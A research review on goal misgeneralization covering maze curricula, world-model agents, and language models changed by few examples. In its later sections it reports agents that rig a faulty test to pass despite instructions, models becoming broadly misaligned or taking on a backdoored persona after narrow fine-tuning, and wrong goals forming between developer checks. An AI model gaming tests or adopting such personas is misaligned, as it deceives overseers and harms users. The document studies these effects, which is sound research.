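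The adversary chooses levels by regret instead of simply choosing those where the agent scores lowest, because the lowest-scoring levels can be impossible ones in which walls completely surround the cheese. The agent learns nothing from these levels because every strategy scores 0. When the researchers tried choosing levels by lowest score, the agents didn't become competent in any levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 in an impossible level, where the agent's score equals the best possible score.

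### What happened in the mazes

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the agent could learn to go to the dish instead of the cheese. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. Training lasted 200 million steps in the first two and 400 million in the third.

With ordinary training on random levels, agents in the corner and keys games learned the right goal only once about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the wrong one. In the dish game, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

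Regret-based training usually needed fewer levels that distinguished the goals. All the versions tested worked in the corner game when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The simpler versions stored high-regret levels and gave them to the agent again. The more advanced versions also made small changes to those levels to produce similar ones. The advanced method with an exact calculation of regret worked well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

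But the exact calculation depends on already knowing how to solve each level. For the keys game, the researchers' program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Without such a program, the best possible score has to be estimated, and the researchers used the highest score the agent had achieved in that level. In levels with many keys and few chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high score by chance, so the estimate was too low and the adversary missed the levels where the agent was going wrong. With this estimate, the advanced method did worse in the keys game than ordinary training.

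The adversary also needs a way to find distinguishing levels. If the original set had none and the changes never moved the cheese relative to the corner, regret-based training couldn't help. When the researchers allowed changes that moved the cheese anywhere, the training worked even though the original set had no distinguishing levels. But a designer has to choose to let the cheese's position vary, and one who hasn't thought of the corner as a possible goal may not think to do so.

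Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Agents trained with the better methods found the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents that did well in most of the maze still failed when the cheese was in a few particular squares.

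## Agents that learn a world model from little data

Some game-playing agents learn from far less play than the CoinRun agents did. Many of them learn a world model and practise on both real events and events the model predicts, so each real event can teach them more. They are the closest existing machines to the fast learner in Byrnes's theory, but researchers have hardly tested what goals they end up with.

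### Practice in imagination

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which consists of three neural networks. The world model compresses each image into a code, then predicts how the code will change after each action and what reward will follow. As in the CoinRun agent, a critic estimates future reward and an actor chooses the actions.

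DreamerV3 stores its experience as it plays. It trains the world model on stretches of this record by comparing each prediction with what came next. Starting from situations in the record, the world model and the actor produce imagined sequences of 16 steps. The critic learns to predict the rewards in these sequences, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. The critic also learns from the recorded sequences, but they have less weight in its training. During play, the actor chooses each move without looking ahead.

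*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned the video game Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It first learned a world model by predicting the video, then learned to imitate the players and predict the rewards for 20 tasks. After that, it practised in simulations generated by the world model, which stayed fixed. It had not played the real game before its hour-long tests, in which it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and found a diamond in 0.7%.

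Two details of the design keep Dreamer 4's goals from biasing its world model's predictions. The agent's current task can affect the predicted future only through its actions, so trying to get a diamond doesn't by itself make the model predict that the agent will get one. The researchers also trained the world model on an even sample of the recordings, because a sample weighted towards successes would have made its predictions too optimistic.

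### Looking ahead before each move

MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, uses its world model when choosing actions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, present a descendant that needs much less experience. Before each move, EfficientZero V2 tries several actions in its world model and follows the promising ones further. It adds the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final situation and takes the action with the highest total. The search results also help train its value function and the network that suggests actions. EfficientZero V2 is therefore fully model-based, whereas DreamerV3 uses its model only in training.

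The two designs also differ in what the world model has to represent. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that MuZero's model only has to predict what matters for planning, not reconstruct what the agent sees. If the colour of a mug had never affected reward, such a model could leave it out, and the agent could not then learn to want blue mugs. DreamerV3's model does learn to reconstruct images, which gives the agent more features to associate with reward, relevant or not. EfficientZero V2 is in between, because its training also compares each predicted situation with the real one that followed.

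Researchers are still extending both designs. *From Observations to Events* (2026) presents a Dreamer-type agent called EADream, and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds a model of separate objects to EfficientZero V2.

### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little data, Atari 100k, uses 26 video games and allows an agent 400,000 frames of each, or about two hours of play. *JEDI* (2026) describes how researchers compare scores across games:

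normalized score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A random player therefore gets 0 and the human gets 1. The human scores come from professional players, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes. Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 0.44 | 0.14 |
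| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

*NASDAQ* (2026) gives DreamerV3 a slightly higher mean of 1.25, taken from its creators' own results.

A few very high scores raise the means. EfficientZero V2 scored about 7.4 in Asterix but 0.19 in Alien, so the median is a better guide to a typical game. BBF learns quickly without planning in a world model. It uses a larger network than EfficientZero V2 and trains more often on each piece of stored experience.

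*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 averaged 3.74 with 10 million frames per game, or about 50 hours. In the same comparison, two older agents without world models, Rainbow and DQN, averaged 1.08 and 0.25.

Two hours is still far more experience than one event, and harder games take much longer. DreamerV3 had 100 million steps, or nearly 1,400 hours of play, to find a diamond in Minecraft without human recordings. Experienced players find one in about 20 minutes, but they have already learned the game.

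An agent also needs a first reward before it can reuse one. DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 both scored 0 in Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road. They probably never got it across, so they had no success to learn from.

### Using one reward a hundred times

The amount of reuse can be very large. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that DreamerV2, the previous version, learned from 468 billion imagined situations while receiving 50 million real inputs, or more than 9,000 imagined situations for each real one.

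Suppose the household robot can learn about only two features, "the owner takes a mug" and "kitchen", and both have a weight of 0. It hands over one mug in the kitchen, gets a reward of 1 and stores the event. It then applies the linear rule from the cake example to this event again and again, with a learning rate of 0.05. Each use raises both weights by 5% of the error, which closes 10% of the gap between them. After n uses, the predicted value of the delivery is:

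V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Uses of the event | Value of the delivery | Value of the empty kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

After one use of the experience, the robot barely values anything. After 100 uses, it fully values the delivery but also gives the empty kitchen half that value. Repeating the experience added no evidence about which feature mattered, whereas 100 real deliveries would probably have included some outside the kitchen. If the reward had been a glitch in the code, the robot would have learned to value the mistake fully after 100 uses.

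Reusing experiences can also speed up correction. Suppose the robot later visits the empty kitchen and gets no reward. Learning from that visit once lowers the kitchen's weight only from 0.50 to 0.475. But if the robot replays the visit and the delivery in turn, 100 times each, the kitchen's weight falls to about 0.05 and the mug's rises to about 0.92, so the visit changes what the robot learns from the delivery.

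Imagining a visit to the empty kitchen would not have the same effect, because the reward in an imagined event comes from the robot's own reward predictor. If that predictor learned from the same delivery, it may also give the kitchen half the credit. In that case, the imagined visit brings a reward of 0.5, which is what the value function predicts, so the error is zero. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly argues that an agent can use imagined events to make its value function and reward predictor agree, but that only real rewards can systematically direct its desires towards particular things in the world.

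Imagination also spreads value to situations that the robot was not in when it got the reward. DreamerV3 multiplies a reward's value by 0.997 for each step of delay. If the kitchen is 100 steps from the garden and the world model can predict the route, being in the garden with a mug to deliver gains about 74% of the delivery's value (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Each imagined sequence is only 16 steps long, but it ends with the critic's estimate of later rewards, so value can spread further back over several sequences. One morning's reward can therefore change the value of places all over the house, and the value wrongly credited to the kitchen spreads in the same way.

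Errors in the world model add to the problem. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the search's value estimates, which rises with errors in the predicted situations, rewards and final values. EfficientZero V2 therefore relies more on recorded rewards early in training and for its newest experience, and uses the search's estimates for older experience. Using recorded rewards helps when the model predicts the wrong reward for a recorded event, but not when the record fits two goals.

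### Finding out what works within one episode

Some agents adapt even faster, without changing their networks. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many tasks and learns how to learn a new one. If it then improves at a task using only its memory of recent actions and rewards, researchers call this *in-context* reinforcement learning.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent that learns a world model from little data in a 3D world of coloured objects. When certain objects are combined, they vanish and new ones appear. The rules for this differ between tasks and may be hidden. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between attempts, but the researchers clear that memory before the next task.

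In one test, combining the wrong pair of objects made them disappear. AdA tried different combinations until it found one that led to a reward, then repeated the solution more efficiently in later attempts. On 30 tasks that the researchers designed, AdA improved about as quickly as human players. Their scores are harder to compare because the human players reported delays in the game's controls.

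AdA doesn't have to infer its goal, however, because it receives a coded description of the goal at the start. A reward indicates that it has just achieved that goal. Harlow's monkeys were in a similar position because they already wanted food. AdA is therefore strong evidence that a machine can learn facts about a task within minutes, but not that it can form a lasting desire that fast.

AdA's training rewarded this kind of inference because AdA had up to six attempts at each task and could use what it learned in the first to earn rewards in the next. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic curriculum favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. At 7.5 steps a second, that is more than 400 years of experience. Its quick learning also reflects what was common in those tasks. AdA failed one test that people could solve, which required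 using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations had been extremely rare in its training.

An agent that also had to infer the goal would depend on its training in the same way. Suppose the reward depended on an object in 90% of its training tasks and on a place in the other 10%. After one reward for a mug in the kitchen, its best guess would be that the mug mattered, with 90% probability. That would be reasonable in a new task of the same kind, but wrong in a home where the place mattered. Training with several attempts per task would teach it to check by trying the mug elsewhere, because a less rewarding attempt could help it earn more reward later.

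Shah and colleagues trained an agent to follow an expert around coloured spheres. When the expert was misleading, the agent kept following it because training hadn't taught the agent to use its own rewards to check whether the expert was right.

### Planners that reject impossible targets

Some planning agents propose their own targets, such as a place to reach next. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when these targets are impossible. Their agents crossed a 12×12 grid full of lava to find a sword and a shield, and then had to defeat a monster. An agent couldn't lose the sword after picking it up, but it might still plan a route through a situation in which it didn't have the sword.

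About 3% of the targets proposed by one agent, Skipper, were situations that could never occur in the game. Another 5% could occur, but Skipper could no longer reach them. The researchers added a separate network that estimates how many steps it will take to reach a target. The count goes up by 1 with each step and stops when the agent reaches the target. If the episode ends first, the count is treated as infinite. The agent rejects a target if the estimate is too high.

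The network would learn little about impossible targets if it trained only on places the agent had reached, so only half of its training examples paired situations from the same episode. A quarter used targets from other episodes of the same task, and the last quarter used targets the agent had invented. With this addition, Skipper pursued fewer impossible targets and did better on new grids. Another planner, LEAP, improved in the same ways. LEAP is more vulnerable to impossible targets because a single one can spoil a whole chain of targets.

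The researchers also tested Dyna, a simpler agent that updates its values using imagined next steps. Cancelling updates that involved impossible steps brought its values closer to the correct ones and improved its play. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn wrong values from its model's mistakes, and that checking the model can prevent some of those wrong values.

But a wrong goal is usually possible to reach. The CoinRun agents could get to the end of the level, and the household robot can carry a mug to an empty kitchen, so a check for impossible targets would not rule out either plan. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) acknowledges that the research did not start from Langosco and colleagues' distinction between goal failures and capability failures, but argues that rejecting impossible targets reduces both. That is true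 if an impossible target counts as a wrong goal, but the agents in Zhao's experiments were still trying to defeat the monster, as the designers intended, and were mistaken about how to do it.

### How little researchers have tested

A better world model could even make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner has a biased reward predictor, improving its predictions of its actions' effects would make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. If the robot's goal is to get mugs into the kitchen and its plans succeed half the time, a world model that raises this to 90% will lead it to leave nearly twice as many mugs in an empty kitchen.

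No published experiment seems to have tested this argument by training a Dreamer-type or MuZero-type agent where the intended goal and a proxy goal coincide, then testing it where they differ. DreamerV3 did well on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, but a score in ordinary CoinRun doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin.

Moving the coin would be an easy first test. The researchers could also check the reward predictor, the critic and the actor separately, since each might have learned something different. If the reward predictor correctly predicted reward at the coin but the actor still ran to the wall, more training in imagination might correct the actor. If the reward predictor predicted reward at the wall instead, more training would strengthen the mistake. Running the same test on EfficientZero V2 would show whether looking ahead matters when the coin is visible.

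Such a test would also have to rule out errors in the world model. *AnyGoal* (2026) gave existing world models new goals in familiar environments and found that they consistently failed on new combinations of familiar situations and actions. For example, a model trained on the Push-T task did badly on Avoid-T, although Avoid-T required only familiar movement around a flat space. An agent that fails to get a moved coin may therefore have the right goal but make bad predictions.

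### How close they are to Byrnes's agent

Many of the parts that Byrnes describes already exist, though no one of these agents has them all:

| Agent | Separate world model | Looks ahead when acting | Learns from its own play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | Yes, starting afresh for each game |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting afresh for each game |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes | No | No, only from recordings |
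| AdA, after training | No | No | Only in memory, until the task ends |

An agent can have a world model without having a separate component for it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of goals requiring several steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and gives a method for extracting the model from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Byrnes's account requires more than knowledge implicit in an agent's choices, because on that account a reward has to attach value to a concept that the agent can use in new plans.

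Dreamer 4 comes closest to the way Byrnes thinks the brain learns about the world. It gained most of its knowledge by predicting video, without any rewards. With a record of the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with a record for all 2,541. It also partly applied what it had learned about actions in the game's ordinary landscape to two other landscapes, where it had seen video but no record of actions. But the designers chose its 20 tasks and labelled their rewards in advance, so it could not add a new task after an unexpected success while playing.

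The main ability DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 lack is *continual learning*, which means adding to knowledge and desires throughout life. They can form new values from rewards, but they learn one game at a time and don't carry desires from one game to the next. Byrnes's cake eater can connect a new pleasure with everything learned before it. An agent that could do the same with a reward might pursue a wrong goal in many more kinds of situations.

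Byrnes also wants a human supervisor to be able to change an AI's goals immediately. Dreamer 4 has a simple version of this, because its choices depend on a label for the current task, and changing the label makes it pursue another of its 20 goals. But the label only selects a goal and can't correct one that was learned wrongly. If training had attached the wrong value to the diamond task, selecting that task would still start the wrong behaviour.

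## Language models changed by one or a few examples

Unlike DreamerV3, which learns each game from scratch, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it sees a new example, so a few examples can change its behaviour a great deal. They may change the model's goals, its skills, or only its style (how it words and sets out its answers), and a test score often doesn't show which.

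The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to put examples in the *prompt*, the text it reads before it answers. The network stays the same, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the network to make it more likely to give the answers in a set of written examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

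Some checks help to tell whether a model's goal, skill or style has changed. If only the style has changed, rewarding answers for their form, whether or not they are correct, should have the same effect. A model with a new skill should solve problems it previously failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. Evidence of a new goal has to come from cases where the model could do what its designer wants but does something else.

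### Ten examples and a needless question

An early case comes from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the values of any unknown letters, then gives the answer. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

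Gopher then behaved correctly on sums with one or three unknowns. But for 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied. Two rules fit all ten examples: "ask about each unknown" and "ask about each unknown, but always ask something". Only a sum with no unknowns could distinguish them, and the examples didn't include one. The description at the top of the prompt favoured the first rule, but the examples seem to have outweighed it.

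Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because Gopher could do the sum. But Gopher may have just copied the format of the examples, where a question always came before an answer, so the case could equally be one of style.

### One accepted cheat

Much newer models can also follow an example that contradicts their instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong result, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. This is specification gaming, because the automatic check accepted code that the designer's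 instructions forbade.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the example. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and when single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat. In live teams, cheats may also have appeared mainly on the problems where cheating was easiest. Vaid avoided this second difficulty by planting records. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, up from 44% with none. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing the planted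 cheat: gpt-4.1 went up to 86%, from 9% without it, and gpt-5.6-terra reached 58%, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. These figures for gpt-5.6-luna come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
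|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The sentence about acceptance, but no cheat | 44% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid suggests that the label gave agents permission and that the cheat showed them a method. If permission was the main cause, the agents had learned a fact about what their team allowed, and their goals needn't have changed. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and the sentence about it was enough to start the cheating. The method alone had a smaller effect. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

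But permission doesn't easily explain why 68% of agents copied a cheat after reading that the cheater had been penalized. Perhaps these models already had a strong tendency to make tests pass, and the example brought it out.

The change mostly stayed within one conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

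A warning worked best if it came before the system accepted the cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one the system had accepted.

### A million attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, so its effects can outlast a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. The model earned a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for any other. One of the problems they tried is about wind pressure on a sail. Solving it requires finding a constant and then taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the training set gave the answer as 12.8.

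The model trained on only one problem but attempted it more than 1.4 million times over 1,400 steps. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts in total. Unlike the household robot's replays of one delivery, every attempt was a new event with its own reward.

MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the table also gives the average over six tests, all in percentages:

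| Training | MATH500 | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| None, but with the sail problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Sail problem, with a reward for any readable final answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, with a reward for the right answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, with a reward for the right answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on a single geometry problem gave scores of 73.6 and 35.7, slightly better than the sail problem and nearly as good as the full set of 1,209. *One Sample to Rule Them All*, a 2026 follow-up, reported that training on one mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

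The third row of the table tests for a change of style. Rewarding any answer the grading program could read, right or wrong, produced about four-fifths of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the gain in the average. Before training, the model put its result in the required box only 60% of the time on MATH500, and up to 40% of its responses ended in repetition. The rest of the gain came only when the reward depended on the answer being right.

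When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for answering 4 instead of the correct answer, it learned to answer 4, but its MATH500 score still rose to 57.0. Training had apparently strengthened useful ways of working along with the wrong answer.

Before step 100, the model was already solving the sail problem correctly almost every time. Under the linear rule from the cake example, learning would then have stopped, because no error would have been left to correct. But the model's average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang and colleagues explain that their training also encouraged varied answers, which caused occasional mistakes that training could still correct. Eventually the model's written reasoning on the sail problem became an unreadable mixture of languages, while its answers to other problems stayed normal.

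### New ability or old ability

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason well and that training on one problem brought this out. Before training, 58% of its attempts at the sail problem ended in 12.7, the more accurate answer. A single problem also contains very little mathematics to learn. The gain also depends on the model. The same problem raised the six-test average of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 17.5 to 19.0.

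*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider debate over whether such training adds ability. Yue and colleagues had earlier found that models without this training catch up with trained ones when both get enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that training mainly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

Zhang and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on a large set of problems. Training raised its success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice of word, or part of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

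These results suggest that training did not teach the model much new mathematics. However, each substituted word affects everything written after it, and knowing when to check a step or try a different approach may itself be a skill.

None of this shows that the model acquired a new goal. The sail problem did slightly distinguish learning to give the exact answer from learning to give the rewarded one, since the exact answer was 12.7 and the rewarded one was 12.8. The model learned to give 12.8, but it kept doing well on other problems, so this doesn't suggest that it had come to prefer inaccurate answers in general.

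### Six thousand insecure programs

Fine-tuning provides the best-known evidence that narrow training can change how a language model behaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect, which they called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

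Betley and colleagues judged 20% of the answers from a model trained on insecure code misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test questions can change such rates substantially, which makes them hard to compare between experiments. The control experiment is more informative than the exact rates. When the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the model must have been learning from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

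Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used 6,000 questions per subject. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

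### How few examples are enough

Six thousand examples are far more than a single experience, though few compared with a language model's original training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training, and the last copy that showed no broad misalignment came between the 8th and 36th steps, depending on the model and the random seed. At 128 examples per step, the models had seen roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples by then.

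Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found similar numbers in OpenAI experiments that mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was bad. A warning sign appeared inside the network when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad, while the model's answers still looked normal.

Other kinds of data can work in much smaller amounts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to describe the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The training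 data fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as if it were the 19th century", and the model generalized in the second way.

Examples in a prompt can have a similar but weaker effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which bad medical or security advice in the prompt made 2% to 17% of answers misaligned, while insecure code had no effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that misalignment spread when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, rather than as evidence to consult.

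### Why the change is broad

Nadaf compares two kinds of explanation. According to the first, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who wrote them and learns to write like a reckless or malicious person, who would give bad answers on every subject. According to the second, training changes whichever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect other behaviour.

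Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation by separating GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Nadaf looked for a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and took the difference in the model's activity as the pattern for the persona. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. But blocking the persona pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow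 behaviour, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to teach that behaviour without the misalignment.

Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, and broad misalignment increased. This makes sense if the model infers what kind of author to imitate. Bad medical advice could come from someone who is careless only about medicine, but bad advice on several subjects makes that less likely. Variety helped the household robot by ruling out wrong goals, but here it favors the explanation that the author is careless in general.

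The broad change may also be easier to find in training. Soligo, Turner and colleagues show in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution fitted the training data more closely and was more robust when they disturbed the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong run that fitted the data as well while keeping the model better aligned.

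Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with this, because their models learned most of the narrow task before the broad change. On average, the last safe copy had 93% of the final skill at writing insecure code. Both findings could be right, because a copy from early in training presumably fits the data less closely than the finished model, and the last improvements in fit may bring about the broad change.

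### Bad examples and good ones

Emergent misalignment is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the training examples were bad. A model that becomes malicious after training on thousands of apparently malicious examples has arguably learned what the examples had in common. Its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization only if the intended goal was to write insecure code and otherwise behave well.

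Harmless training data can also have bad effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless false statements, and that the effect was larger when a model more strongly believed the statements were wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) comes closest to goal misgeneralization, because every training example showed behaviour that was right in its own setting, and the models then repeated that behaviour in settings where it was wrong. In tests on gender equality, their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

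It's less certain that any of these models gained a new goal. The change goes beyond tone, since about 82% of Nadaf's persona pattern lay outside a comparable pattern for writing style. But most of the tests record single answers, such as telling someone who needs money to rob a bank. A model could write that while playing a villain and never pursue a harmful plan over many steps. Long tasks with chances to do harm would provide better evidence.

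The effect was easy to reverse. After Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but the model was then more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. A taste aversion forms after one illness and takes several harmless tastes to remove. The model's misalignment took thousands of examples to create and only 120 to nearly remove, perhaps because the model had already had long training as a helpful assistant.

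### How far the results apply to other learners

Byrnes thinks that language models are too unlike reinforcement learners for their behavior, good or bad, to show how a brain-like AI would behave. A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to continue human text, so it can act kindly or cruelly without ever having been rewarded for it, whereas a brain-like agent would get its desires from rewards.

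The evidence for personas gives this view some support. If training on insecure code makes a model malicious by activating a character it learned from human writing, an agent that had never read human writing might not generalize that way. The single-problem experiments also took over a million attempts and mostly improved abilities the model already had, which is very different from gaining a desire from one bite of cake.

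Other researchers treat language models as the best available evidence because the models are highly capable and can generalize from a few examples. Shah and colleagues list Gopher alongside game-playing agents and argue that goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system. They are right that the problem is general, but the goal a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, and Byrnes's objection is strongest on that point.

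One experiment makes the two kinds of learner easier to compare. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving inaccurate answers, without showing it any to copy, and it still became broadly misaligned. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the broad pattern of misalignment was already present in the model and easy to activate. However, o3-mini had already learned from human text, so the experiment doesn't show what a learner without that training would do.

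A more direct test would be to take an agent that had never seen human text, reward it for one narrow kind of harm, and check whether it became harmful in other ways. If it did, personas from human writing couldn't be the whole explanation. Even if it didn't, a brain-like agent that grew up among people might still be at risk, because it would form its own concepts of different kinds of people, and a reward could make it want to be like one of them.

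## Whether fast goal learning makes wrong goals harder to catch

Developers mostly correct wrong goals by trial and error. *The technical alignment problem* calls this the usual agent debugging loop. Developers train the agent, watch what it does, and if it does the wrong thing, change the reward function or the training environment and try again. The loop works only if the wrong goal already exists when the developer looks, shows in the agent's behavior, and can still be changed. An agent that gains desires from single events could make all three conditions harder to meet. But it might also lose a wrong desire as quickly as it gained one.

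### Goals that form between checks

Suppose a developer checks an agent every 1,000 episodes, and the agent gets one reward per episode. If the agent needs 10,000 rewards to form a goal, the developer can check it about ten times while the goal is still weak. If it needs only one, it can pass a check, form the goal in the next episode and pursue it for hundreds more before the developer checks again.

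Some language models change almost this abruptly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had slightly more effect than using the full set and took fewer than 20 updates, at 16 examples per update. Schreiber and Goldstein's models needed more examples but a similar number of updates.

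The choice of examples also mattered. Training on the most influential 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. One pass through 1% of the data had little effect, but repeating the most influential 1% restored most of the misalignment.

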